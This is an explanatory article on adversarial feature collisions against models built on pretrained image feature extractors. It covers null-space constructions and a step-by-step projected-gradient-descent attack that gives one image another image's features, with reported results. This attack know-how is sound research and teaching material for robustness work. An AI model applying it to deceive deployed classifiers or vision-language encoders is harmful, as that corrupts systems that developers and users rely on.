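# Adversarial feature collisions: how small input changes can control models built on a pretrained feature extractor

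## Pretrained feature extractors and the models built on them

A pretrained feature extractor is a neural network, already trained on a large body of data, that turns each input into a fixed-length list of numbers called a feature vector. Training such a network takes more data and computing power than most developers have, so they download a public one, attach a small model that maps feature vectors to the answers they need, and train that small model on their own examples. This is a form of transfer learning, in which a network trained for one task is reused for another, called the downstream task. It also creates a security problem, because anyone who can control the feature vector through small changes to the input can control the model built on it. One way to do this is a feature collision, in which an altered input gets nearly the same feature vector as a very different input.

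### From image to vector to answer

A colour image is an array of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), so an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 numbers. ResNet-50, a widely used image network with 50 layers, passes these through successive banks of filters and averages the result over all positions in the image, which leaves 2,048 numbers. A final layer converts those into scores for a fixed list of categories. Removing that layer leaves a feature extractor f, which maps an input x to z = f(x). Newer extractors are mostly vision transformers, which cut the image into small square patches, process the patches together and usually summarise the whole image in a single vector.

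The individual numbers in z rarely have a meaning anyone could name. The vector as a whole is useful because pictures that the network has learned to treat as similar get nearby vectors. Some extractors learn this from labelled pictures. SigLIP, an image encoder from Google, learned it by matching pictures to their captions. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, trained a family of extractors on 142 million images without labels or captions, partly by pushing the network to give matching outputs for different crops of the same picture.

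The small model on top is the head, g. In the simplest case it is a single linear layer that computes

s = Wz + b,

where W is a matrix with one row of weights per class and b holds one offset per class. The entries of s are the logits, one raw score for each class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

If the logits for three classes are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%, and the classifier predicts the first class. A ten-class head on ResNet-50 has 20,490 parameters, while the network below it has roughly 25 million.

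The head receives z and nothing else. Whatever differences between inputs f erases, no head can recover, however well anyone trains it.

This can cause trouble without any attacker. Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, planted tiny marks and patches of blur in chest X-rays and trained linear classifiers on the extractors' feature vectors to tell altered images from clean ones. They scored the classifiers by AUC, a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. For the smaller alterations, classifiers on the usual whole-image vector scored between 0.500 and 0.524. When the researchers instead took the features of only those patches that overlapped the mark, from the same run of the same network, the score rose to about 1.0. The network had registered the marks, and the step that condenses everything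 into one vector had lost them. Meanwhile the whole-image vectors scored between 0.642 and 0.913 on diseases that show in the overall anatomy, so an ordinary benchmark would have given no warning. (A linear classifier at chance does not prove that the two sets of vectors are identical, and a more flexible head might have found a trace of the marks.)

### Freezing and fine-tuning

A developer can freeze a downloaded extractor, leaving its weights unchanged, and train only the head. If the head is linear, this is called linear probing. The developer can instead fine-tune the extractor, which means continuing to train its weights together with the head.

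When labels are plentiful, fine-tuning tends to beat training a classifier on frozen features, though often not by much. On ImageNet, the standard image-classification benchmark, Oquab and colleagues reached 86.5% accuracy with a linear head on their largest frozen extractor and 88.5% after fine-tuning, and concluded that fine-tuning was optional. With few labels, frozen features can do better. *Freeze, Diffuse, Decode* (2025), a study of antimicrobial peptides, found fine-tuning the best method on the full data but the weakest with 20 labelled examples, where it trailed the frozen features by up to 0.14 AUC. It caught up only at around 100 examples. Fine-tuning's results at 20 labels also varied so much between runs that several of the gaps were not statistically significant. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026) found a similar pattern in text, where a classifier on a frozen encoder beat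 full fine-tuning by an average of 5.31 percentage points with 16 labelled examples per class. The likely reason is that a handful of examples cannot determine millions of weights, so chance decides which of the many possible solutions training reaches. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2025), which concerns dividing cells in tissue images, likewise recommends linear probing when labels are scarce because so few parameters need training.

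Fine-tuning can also damage what the extractor already does well. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared fine-tuning with training only the head on ten benchmarks that include test data from a different source than the training data. Fine-tuning had higher average accuracy on familiar data (85% versus 83%) but lower accuracy on unfamiliar data (59% versus 66%). They attribute this to the head starting with random weights. While the head is still poor, fine-tuning changes the features of the training examples to suit it. The features of unlike inputs change much less, so the finished head fits them badly. Training the head first and then fine-tuning avoided most of this problem, and beat plain fine-tuning by 1 percentage point on familiar data and 10 on unfamiliar data.

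A frozen extractor also saves computation. It gives the same vector for the same image every time, so a developer can compute all the vectors once and store them. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes doing this for the images used to train a family of language models, so that the image encoder added no computation to the language models' training.

Freezing the extractor is not always the best choice. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) says that linear probing often falls short on fine-grained work such as outlining tumours, and *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) reports large gains from training the image encoder further. *DinoDental* (2026) compares frozen, fine-tuned and LoRA versions of one extractor on dental images. LoRA is a compromise that keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added alongside them. The choice matters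 for security because an attacker can download the exact extractor a product uses if it was frozen, but only the network it was derived from if it was fine-tuned.

### One extractor in many systems

A single extractor can support many tasks. Light heads on the same frozen DINOv2 features classify images, label each pixel by object, estimate depth, retrieve similar pictures and recognise actions in video. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) presents DINOv2's successor as a universal image encoder, a single frozen network that can feed several tasks at once from one pass over an image. The paper lists histopathology, medical imaging, remote sensing and astronomy among the fields where such extractors are useful.

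Vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about pictures, also contain such extractors. In Gemma 3, Google DeepMind adapted a SigLIP encoder of about 400 million parameters, froze it, and built it into three language models of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. If a picture causes the encoder to produce misleading features, all three models therefore receive the same ones.

PaliGemma is an earlier Google model that joins a SigLIP encoder to a Gemma language model. According to the model's own report, *PaliGemma* (Beyer, Steiner and colleagues, 2024), training starts from a public SigLIP checkpoint and then updates the whole system on images and text together, a stage in which "nothing is frozen". *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026), which calls reused backbones "a single point of failure", describes PaliGemma's encoder as frozen, but this is true only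 for people who use the released model without training it further. *PaliGemma 2* (2024) starts again from the same public SigLIP checkpoint and pairs it with larger language models.

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), four of the five models keep a frozen image encoder, while the 12-billion-parameter model has none and feeds patches of raw pixels into the language model through a single large matrix. If that design spreads, fewer systems will share a separate extractor, but for now shared extractors and their weaknesses remain common. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) points out that most transfer learning starts from a few standard public models, so an attacker who prepares for all of them can reach many systems without knowing their details.

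### Adversarial examples and their budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong while a person notices little or nothing. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces the idea to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier theory. In 2013 two groups, led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, independently found an efficient way to make such inputs. Because a network is differentiable, anyone who has its weights can compute the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which a small change to each pixel would move the output. The attacker changes all the pixels slightly in the harmful direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Together, 150,528 small changes can move the output a long way even if each one is invisible.

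To state how large a change is allowed, researchers write the altered input as x + δ, where δ is the perturbation, and require ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The number ε is the perturbation budget. Two ways of measuring δ dominate:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number: ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²).

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or about 0.03. It allows every value in the image to change by up to 8 steps at once, so a red value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. If all 150,528 values move by the full amount, the ℓ2 norm of the change is about 12.2. Changing a single value from 0 to 255 gives an ℓ2 norm of only 1, but that change is more than 30 times the ℓ∞ budget. Interpreting a budget therefore requires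 knowing its norm and, for ℓ2, the image size.

### What an attacker can change, and what an attacker knows

Attacks also differ in when they happen. An evasion attack alters an input to a trained model, such as a photograph submitted to a content filter. A poisoning attack alters or adds training examples, and the harm appears once a model has learned from them. The attacker does not need to control the labels. They can post subtly altered pictures online and wait for a developer to collect and correctly label them. This is called a clean-label attack, and checking the labels does not reveal it because every altered example is labeled correctly.

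NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about a system, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about it and can at most query it. Gray-box attackers fall in between, and include those who know how a system turns inputs into features but not the rest. When a model is built on a pretrained extractor, some things about it are easier for an attacker to learn than others. The extractor is often a public download, while the head usually sits on the developer's own servers. The downstream labels may be easy to guess from what the product does. The training data may be private, or partly public if the developer gathered it from the web.

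An attacker who has both the extractor and the head can backpropagate from a chosen wrong output to the input pixels. An attacker who has only the extractor and some data similar to the developer's can train a substitute head and attack that, hoping that the real head has similar decision boundaries.

The most important case here is the attacker who has only the extractor. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, assume exactly this: the attacker downloads a public encoder, knows nothing of the downstream task, and looks for a δ within the budget such that

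g(f(x + δ)) ≠ g(f(x))

for a head g that the attacker has never seen. A change in f(x) alone is not enough, since almost any change to the pixels shifts the features a little. The shift has to be large enough, or in the right direction, to carry the vector across a boundary whose position is unknown. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, deal with this by disrupting the features as much as the budget permits, and then measure the damage on several downstream tasks. Fine-tuning does not necessarily stop such attacks: Lei and colleagues cite earlier methods that still work after the developer has tuned the model on private data.

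## What counts as a feature collision

In a feature collision, the altered input has the same feature vector z as some other input. A displacement attack only pushes z as far from its original value as the budget permits, without aiming for a particular feature vector.

An exact collision is a pair of different inputs, x₁ and x₂, with f(x₁) = f(x₂). Every head gives both inputs the same answer, since it receives the same numbers for both. For example, if an extractor adds up the two pixels of a two-pixel picture, the pictures (3, 5) and (4, 4) collide exactly because both give 8.

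In a near collision the two vectors differ, but so little that the head treats them alike. How little depends on the head. Suppose a linear head picks class i for x₁, with a logit that exceeds the logit of class j by m. If the feature vector moves by Δz, this lead changes by at most ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₂ ‖Δz‖₂, where wᵢ and wⱼ are the two classes' rows of weights. The answer therefore stays the same as long as

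‖Δz‖₂ < m / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₂

for every other class j. With a lead of 2 and weight rows that lie 0.5 apart, the vector can move by anything up to 4. An attacker who has never seen the head knows neither m nor the weights, and so has to bring the two vectors as close together as possible.

In an adversarial collision, an attacker uses a perturbation within the budget to make inputs that people see as different collide exactly or nearly. Typically the attacker starts from one picture, say a dog x_a, and looks for a δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x_a + δ) ≈ f(x_b), where x_b is a truck. The head then assigns both the same label, so it must get at least one of them wrong. The attacker may also alter both pictures. Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao study collisions between such pairs in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*.

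Many collisions are harmless. Two photographs of the same dog, taken a second apart, should have nearly the same feature vector. The X-rays with and without small planted marks, which linear classifiers could not tell apart, are a borderline case. The marks could matter to a doctor, but nobody chose them to steer the features. Conversely, an adversarial example need not involve a collision, since a perturbation can move z across a decision boundary into a region where no ordinary picture's feature vector lies.

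Researchers have used the term in more than one sense. In *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets*, Li, Zhang and Malik (2019) say a feature collision occurs whenever several inputs share the same features, however different their pixels. They note that Shafahi and colleagues used the term in 2018 for an input that has the features of one example but pixels close to those of an example from another class. This narrower sense is the adversarial collision defined above.

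### Excessive invariance and excessive sensitivity

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) distinguish two ways a network and a person can disagree about a change to a picture. A network is too sensitive if its answer changes when a person considers the change irrelevant, as in the familiar adversarial example. It is too invariant if a change that turns the picture into something else does not change its internal values at all. They call an input of the second kind an invariance-based adversarial example and place no limit on the size of the change.

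To produce such inputs, they built an image classifier that can also run backwards, from outputs to pixels. It uses 1,000 of its outputs as the logits for the ImageNet classes and ignores the rest. The researchers combined the logits of one picture with the remaining outputs of another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second picture but had exactly the logits of the first. The classifier's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of a standard 18-layer ResNet. An optimisation method gave approximately the same effect on an ordinary 152-layer ResNet. These inputs collide in the logits, which is a weaker condition than colliding in z. In the invertible network, the ignored outputs still contain whatever distinguishes the pictures, so another head could use it.

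Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to cross-entropy, the usual training objective. It trains a network to find features that predict the label, but once a few features do that well, using others does little to lower the loss.

They also observe that the same input can show both failures, depending on which image it is compared with. An altered dog image with a truck's features shows excessive sensitivity when compared with the original dog, because the pixels have barely changed but the features have moved a long way. It shows excessive invariance when compared with the truck, because everything visible is different but the features are the same. The attacker's budget is measured from the original dog, so excessive sensitivity is what makes the attack possible with small noise.

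This follows from the triangle inequality. Suppose that no permitted perturbation moves the features of x_a by more than r. The altered dog can then come within a distance t of the truck's features only if

‖f(x_a) − f(x_b)‖ ≤ r + t.

If the dog and the truck start out further apart than that, no collision between them is possible within the budget. The network may still be invariant to many kinds of large changes. For example, someone could paint over a truck until it looked like something else while keeping its features, but the result would not be a dog photograph with a little noise added.

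Reducing sensitivity can create a different vulnerability. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist small perturbations were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended ones. Some of these examples were within the perturbation budget. Evidently, a permitted change can sometimes alter what a picture shows, in which case the features should change too.

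### Why exact collisions must exist

*Exact feature collisions in neural networks* (Ozbulak, Rao and colleagues, 2026) defines three kinds of collision. A generic collision occurs at a layer when two different inputs produce the same output there. An activation-induced collision occurs when the values differ before the activation function (the simple nonlinear operation that follows a layer's weights) but are the same after it. A weight-induced collision occurs when the difference between two inputs to a layer lies in the null space of its weight matrix, which means that multiplying the difference by the matrix gives zero. Once two inputs collide at one layer, they collide at every later layer that depends on it.

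Generic collisions exist simply because the feature vector is smaller than the image. ResNet-50 turns 150,528 numbers into 2,048, and Ozbulak and colleagues cite a theorem by Brouwer that no continuous map into a space of fewer dimensions can be one-to-one. For stored images, whose values are whole numbers, counting is enough to prove this. An image of this size takes up 150,528 × 8 = 1,204,224 bits, while 2,048 feature values of 32 bits each take up 65,536. There are far more possible images than feature vectors, so some images must share one.

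The same counting argument applies even to pictures that nobody could tell apart. If each value in a photograph can either stay the same or move by one step out of 255, there are 2^150,528 possible pictures and at most 2^65,536 feature vectors, so some of these pictures must collide exactly. But they all show the same thing, so the head should treat them alike.

Knowing how many collisions exist is not enough to find them. *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets* (2026) studies when they become hard to find in a single layer whose inputs and outputs are all either 1 or −1. The difficulty depends on the activation function and the ratio of outputs to inputs. The paper excludes continuous inputs because their collisions are easy to find with linear algebra.

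Activation-induced collisions are easiest to see with ReLU, a common activation function that replaces every negative number with zero, so −5 and −10 both become 0. Li and colleagues worked out that to match a target's output at a ReLU layer, an input has to reproduce every positive value exactly, but the layer's other values before ReLU only have to be zero or negative. If the layer has d inputs and the target makes N₊ of its units positive, with N₊ smaller than d, the matching inputs form a polytope, a flat-sided region, in a space of at least d − N₊ dimensions.

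They tested this on a small network that reads handwritten digits with 96.64% accuracy. Its first layer maps 784 pixels to 256 units, so the space has at least 528 dimensions. Starting from a picture of a different digit, they searched for five corners of a region whose points all have nearly the same features as a particular 7. They then mixed the five corners at random to make 2,000 new pictures. The network classified every one as a 7 with a confidence of 1.0, although the corners were clearly not 7s.

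VGG-16, an older image network, also classified all pictures made the same way as the target's class, with average confidence between 0.963 and 0.996. In a further test, the researchers built pictures only from patches of real photographs, to make the differences easier to see. Starting from a church, they found a region of pictures that share a cleaver's features. VGG-16 classified all samples from this region as the cleaver's class, with an average confidence of 0.80, compared with 0.999 for the cleaver itself. These are near collisions, since the search only matches the features approximately.

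A network can avoid losing information to ReLU if its layers are wide enough. The pair ReLU(t), ReLU(−t) preserves a number t, while ReLU(t) alone loses it whenever t is negative. Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues prove in *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020) that a ReLU layer can be one-to-one on all inputs only if it has at least twice as many outputs as inputs. If the weights are random, large layers need more than 3.3 times as many, and 10.5 times as many is enough. But a layer that isn't one-to-one on all inputs may still be one-to-one on the inputs it actually receives. For example, a second ReLU placed directly after the first loses nothing, because its inputs are never negative.

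Other standard operations lose information. Max-pooling keeps only the largest number in a group, so (1, 4, 9) and (0, 4, 9) both become 9. Layer normalisation, which vision transformers use, subtracts the average, so (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) give the same result.

### The null-space search

Weight-induced collisions are the easiest to construct. If φ is a non-zero vector with Wφ = 0, then

W(x + βφ) = Wx + βWφ = Wx

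for any number β. In the two-pixel example W = (1, 1) and φ = (1, −1), which is how one gets from (3, 5) to (4, 4).

Ozbulak and colleagues apply this to the first layer of a trained network and call the method the null-space search. They compute basis vectors for the layer's null space and add a multiple of one to the picture. This leaves the first layer's output unchanged, so the outputs of all later layers stay the same too, whether the network classifies pictures or outlines the objects in them. The method requires no gradients or target picture.

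The table gives the dimension of the null space found in the first layer of several networks. A window is the piece of the picture that the layer processes at one time.

| Network | Numbers in each window | Outputs per window | Null-space dimension | Do windows overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 363 | 64 | 299 | Yes |
| ResNet-50 | 147 | 64 | 84 | Yes |
| VGG-16 | 27 | 64 | 0 | Yes |
| DeiT-Tiny | 768 | 192 | 576 | No |
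| ViT-Base | 768 | 768 | 13 | No |
| ViT-Large | 768 | 1,024 | 0 | No |

Most of these figures are close to the number of inputs minus the number of outputs. AlexNet's first layer turns 363 numbers into 64, which leaves 299 dimensions that cannot affect the output. VGG-16's first layer turns 27 numbers into 64, which leaves none. ViT-Base's has as many outputs as inputs, so its 13 dimensions exist only because some of the trained weights are redundant. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers*, count 2 for a ViT-Base with the same patch size. The two groups may have used different versions of the weights or different cut-offs for treating a tiny number as zero.

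VGG-16's later layers have null spaces, with 53,357 dimensions in total across the network, but these are harder to exploit. An attacker would need a picture whose features just before the layer equal the original picture's features plus φ. Finding one means solving a system of nonlinear equations that may have no solution. The 2022 preprint, *Exact Feature Collisions in Neural Networks* by Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, treated a null space in any layer as proof of a collision. The 2026 version makes this claim only for the first layer.

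Even there, the argument is complete only when windows do not overlap. ViT-Base cuts the picture into patches that share no pixels, so a null-space pattern added to one patch does not affect any other. ResNet-50 slides a 7 × 7 window across the picture two pixels at a time, so a pixel away from the edge belongs to between 9 and 16 windows. A pattern that has no effect in one window also appears, shifted, in neighbouring windows, and must have no effect in those either.

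Ozbulak and colleagues give every window the same φ in an "unfolded" picture, a table with one row per window. Each pixel occurs many times in this table, which corresponds to a real picture only if all copies of a pixel agree. When windows are two pixels apart, the pattern must therefore repeat every two pixels, which leaves 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 numbers to choose. These 12 numbers must satisfy 63 equations for the pattern to lie in ResNet-50's null space, and in general only a blank pattern satisfies them all.

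Different windows could receive different patterns, so a proper test has to treat the whole convolution as one large matrix acting on the whole picture, which is how Puthawala and colleagues describe convolutional layers. For ResNet-50, this matrix turns 150,528 numbers into 802,816, so it need not have a null space. It may still have one if none of the filters respond to some fine texture. Ozbulak and colleagues report a visibly distorted picture for which ResNet-50's output did not change. But the figure of 84 applies only to single windows and is not a count of such patterns in a whole picture. The collisions that ResNet-50 cannot avoid arise much later, mainly where it averages 100,352 values down to 2,048.

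Rounding also makes these collisions less exact than they are in theory. The 2022 preprint reports that the first layer's response to a computed φ can reach about 10⁻⁷ in single precision, and that later layers may amplify it. The 2026 version reports responses below 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ throughout ResNet-50 and describes them as negligible. Saving the altered picture as an ordinary image file would disturb the collision far more, because it rounds each pixel value to a whole number.

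### What a null-space change can do

A null-space change does not affect the prediction. If a picture of a dog still looks like a dog after the change, the network has correctly ignored noise. An error occurs only when β is so large that nobody can recognise the dog, but the network still classifies the picture as a dog with the same confidence.

Ozbulak and colleagues also add null-space patterns to pictures that another attack has already altered. This yields any number of further adversarial examples with the same wrong prediction, so they conclude that the risk is worse than researchers had thought. The extra copies might get past a filter that looks for known malicious files. However, only the other attack moves the features, and the null-space pattern does not make them easier to move.

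The more direct harm is to tools that use a network's features to measure how alike two pictures are. Researchers use one such tool, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), to judge whether a person would notice a change. Ozbulak and colleagues compared 100 pictures with null-space versions of them at increasing values of β. LPIPS rated the pictures as identical however strong the distortion, while PSNR, which is computed from the pixels, detected the change. The result should depend on which network LPIPS uses, because of its three options (AlexNet, VGG and SqueezeNet), only AlexNet has a first-layer null space by Ozbulak and colleagues' count. Anyone who has the weights can check for null-space patterns directly. *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) proposes measuring how much of an input lies in the null space and flagging inputs with an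 unusually large share.

Researchers disagree about whether null spaces are a weakness. Ozbulak and colleagues suggest shrinking them during training and hope to use their size as a measure of adversarial risk, though they have not yet tested whether the two are related. Liu and colleagues instead try to enlarge them. They search for noise that barely affects the output of a vision transformer's deeper layers, then add it to pictures' features and fine-tune the network on the result, so that the network learns to ignore more of this noise. They report that this makes the network more robust to both adversarial and natural changes.

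Liu and colleagues are more convincing here, at least about small perturbations, because an attacker cannot move the features by changing the input in a direction that the extractor ignores. VGG-16's first layer also has no null space, yet Li and colleagues still found pictures whose features collide with those of a cleaver, so the size of that null space is not a reliable measure of risk.

### How far away the nearest collision is

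With an unlimited budget, an attacker can always produce a collision between two classes by replacing the dog with the truck. The useful quantity is the smallest change that achieves the same thing,

ε*(x_a, x_b) = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x_a + δ) ≈ f(x_b).

ε*, the size of the smallest change δ that produces a collision, can never exceed the distance between the dog and truck pictures. If it is close to that distance, the attacker has to make the dog look like a truck. If it is below 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, the change will be hard to see. The counting argument and the dimension of a null space don't give an estimate of ε*, so estimating it requires a search for δ, usually by optimising the dog picture to bring its features closer to the truck picture's.

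Researchers produced feature collisions before deep networks became dominant in image recognition. HOG (histogram of oriented gradients) is a hand-designed feature extractor that divides a picture into patches and records the directions in which brightness changes in each. Tatu, Lauze and colleagues (2011), in *Exploring the representation capabilities of the HOG descriptor*, altered one picture to give it the HOG features of another while keeping its original appearance. This worked when the patches hardly overlapped, but less well as the overlap grew. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, describe the result in terms of SIFT, a closely related set of features, and say that any two pictures can be altered until their SIFT features are nearly identical.

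They also noticed that these collisions seemed to conflict with other work, including their own, showing that one can largely reconstruct a picture from its HOG or SIFT features. That should be impossible if very different pictures share the same features. They argue that the collisions depend on carefully constructed noise that is very unlikely to occur in a natural picture. An extractor can therefore give ordinary photographs clearly different features and still let an attacker create collisions by adding such noise.

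## How a small perturbation can imitate another input's features

In a deep network, an attacker can find collisions by following gradients. To give the dog picture x_a (the source) the features of the truck picture x_b (the guide), the attacker looks for the δ that minimises

‖f(x_a + δ) − f(x_b)‖₂² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The formula contains no head and no labels, so the attacker needs only the extractor and two pictures.

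### The optimisation step by step

The attacker runs the guide through the extractor once and stores its feature vector. Starting from δ = 0, the attacker then repeats four steps:

1. Run x_a + δ through the extractor and subtract the guide's feature vector. This gives the gap r = f(x_a + δ) − f(x_b).
2. Backpropagate from the squared length of r to the pixels. The resulting gradient is 2Jᵀr, where J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how fast each feature changes with each pixel value.
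3. Change every pixel value slightly in the direction opposite to the gradient, which shrinks the gap.
4. Cut back any change larger than ε, and any pixel value that has left the range from 0 to 1.

This procedure is called projected gradient descent. The Jacobian changes as the image changes, so the attacker has to recompute the gradient at each step, often for several hundred steps. The search can also get stuck at a δ that no small adjustment improves, even though a better one exists elsewhere, so a failed search doesn't prove that there is no collision within the budget.

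### The first collisions in deep networks

Sabour, Cao and colleagues introduced this attack in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2016). They used L-BFGS-B, an optimiser that accepts lower and upper limits on each pixel value, and usually let each value change by up to 10 out of 255. The noise was barely visible at that setting, and they found no natural image in which a viewer could see the guide image.

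Most of their tests used CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier that turns 154,587 input numbers into 4,096 features at a late layer called FC7. They drew 100 random source-guide pairs and matched the features at FC7. CaffeNet gave the altered picture the guide's class in 95% of cases and never gave it the source's class. Other networks, including AlexNet, GoogLeNet and two trained partly or wholly on scenes, gave the guide's class in 97% to 100% of cases.

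A matching label only shows that the features crossed a decision boundary, so the researchers also measured distances, using over 20,000 pairs. With a limit of only 5 steps, the attack failed to bring the features at least 20% closer to the guide's in just 0.1% of pairs. In a separate table, they give the average distance left between the altered picture and the guide, as a share of the distance between source and guide:

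| Largest change allowed (out of 255) | Distance left at FC7 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 32% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 15 | 7% |
| 25 | 5% |

The altered picture was often the guide's nearest neighbour in feature space, and much closer to it than pictures of the same class usually are to their own nearest neighbours. At a limit of 10, only 8% of altered pictures were closer to their source than two pictures of the source's class are to each other on average.

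For 100 pairs per network, the researchers also compared the three nearest neighbours of the altered picture with those of the guide. The two pictures shared all three neighbours in 71% of pairs on CaffeNet and 91% on an AlexNet trained on scenes. They shared at least two in 95% to 100% of pairs, depending on the network.

An altered picture's features could be close to the guide's and still be unlike those of any natural picture. To check this, Sabour and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the features of 15 pictures near the guide in feature space and measured how likely the altered picture's features were under it. They also compared the directions from the altered picture to those 15 neighbours with the directions from the guide to them. In both tests, the altered pictures resembled the guide's ordinary neighbours. The results were similar whether or not CaffeNet had trained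 on the guide, so memorisation of training pictures is an unlikely cause.

Ordinary adversarial examples, which the researchers made by optimising for a wrong label, did not pass as natural in this way, because the Gaussian around their nearest neighbour fitted them poorly. They also kept more of the source's internal activity. At the fifth convolutional layer, the units active for the source and the altered picture overlapped by 70%, compared with 33% for feature collisions. Collisions would therefore be harder to detect with a filter that looks for unusual feature vectors.

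### Why a small change can be enough

The arithmetic is simple for a linear extractor. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and the extractor computes 100 features, each a weighted sum of all pixels with random weights. Then f(x) = Ax, where A is a 100 × 10,000 matrix. Let d = x_b − x_a be the difference between guide and source, and suppose its ℓ2 length is 30. Pixels then typically differ by 30/√10,000 = 0.3, so the two pictures look very different.

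For an exact collision, δ has to satisfy

Aδ = Ad.

Setting δ = d works, but it replaces the dog with the truck. To find a smaller solution, split d into two parts at right angles to each other. One part is a combination of the rows of A, which are the directions that the features measure. The other part lies in the null space of A, so the attacker can leave it out. The smallest δ is the first part alone, which is the projection of d onto the feature directions:

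δ* = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹Ad.

The rows of A span 100 of the 10,000 dimensions. Because they point in random directions, they capture on average 100/10,000, or 1%, of the squared length of d. The squared length of d is 900, so that of δ* is about 9, and δ* has a length of about

30 × √(100/10,000) = 3.

This is a typical change of 0.03 per pixel, or about 8 steps out of 255. The altered dog is still about 29.8 away from the truck in pixel space, but all 100 of its features match the truck's exactly.

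The 0.03 is an average, and some pixels change by several times as much. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit can spread the change more evenly, though this makes δ slightly longer. In this example, the limit needs to be about 0.04, or 10 steps out of 255.

With k features and n pixels, the length of the smallest perturbation is about ‖d‖√(k/n). The cost therefore grows with the square root of the number of features, so four times as many features require twice the change:

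| Features to match | Length of smallest δ | Typical change per pixel | In steps out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.03 | 8 |
| 400 | 6 | 0.06 | 15 |
| 2,500 | 15 | 0.15 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 0.3 | 77 |

With 10,000 independent features, the only solution is to turn the dog into the truck.

If ResNet-50's 2,048 features were random weighted sums of its 150,528 input values, and two pictures differed by 0.3 per value on a scale from 0 to 1, then a typical change of 0.035 per value, or about 9 of 255 steps, could give one picture the other's features. This estimate is rough because real features are neither random nor linear, but it is close to the limits researchers commonly set on such changes.

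The directions of the features matter as much as their number. Suppose one feature is the average brightness of the picture, and the truck picture is 0.3 brighter than the dog picture at every pixel. The smallest change to the dog picture that matches this feature is to brighten every pixel by 0.3, a change of length 30. A small change can produce a collision only if the features measure directions in which the two pictures differ little. Sabour and colleagues also found that the number of features was a poor predictor of how close their attack got to the guide. It got closer at CaffeNet's third convolutional layer, which has 64,896 outputs, than at an earlier layer with 43,264.

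### Where the attack failed

The formula may explain one of the failures that Sabour and colleagues report. On low-resolution pictures and handwritten characters, the attack worked only some of the time, and in the other cases they had to raise the limit until traces of the guide became visible. A handwritten digit in the usual format has 784 pixels. By the formula, matching 100 random features of a picture that differs by 0.3 per pixel would take a typical change of 0.107, or 27 steps out of 255, which is easy to see.

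The other failure involved a CaffeNet fine-tuned on Flickr Style, a set of photographs sorted by visual style. When the researchers tried to match the guide's features at FC7, the search often stopped far from the guide, though matching its class scores still worked. They suggest that fine-tuning had distorted the general-purpose features, so minimising Euclidean distance at FC7 was no longer useful. If so, the network was still vulnerable to an attacker who also had its final layer.

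### Linearity and random weights

Researchers disagree about why trained networks have such collisions. An early explanation, by Goodfellow and colleagues, is that networks behave too much like linear functions, so many tiny changes to the input add up, as in the example above.

Sabour and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the network with its linear approximation at the source picture, f(x_a) + Jδ, and optimising δ on that approximation. The resulting pictures kept at least 80% of the original distance from the guide. The full attack reduced the distance to 50% or less at every layer they tested from the second convolutional layer up, although the lower layers needed a limit of about 20 steps. They concluded that linearity may not explain feature collisions.

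This is good evidence that the network is not linear across the whole budget, but it could still be nearly linear over much shorter distances. The full attack recomputes the Jacobian at every step, so it can follow a curved path made of many short, almost straight pieces.

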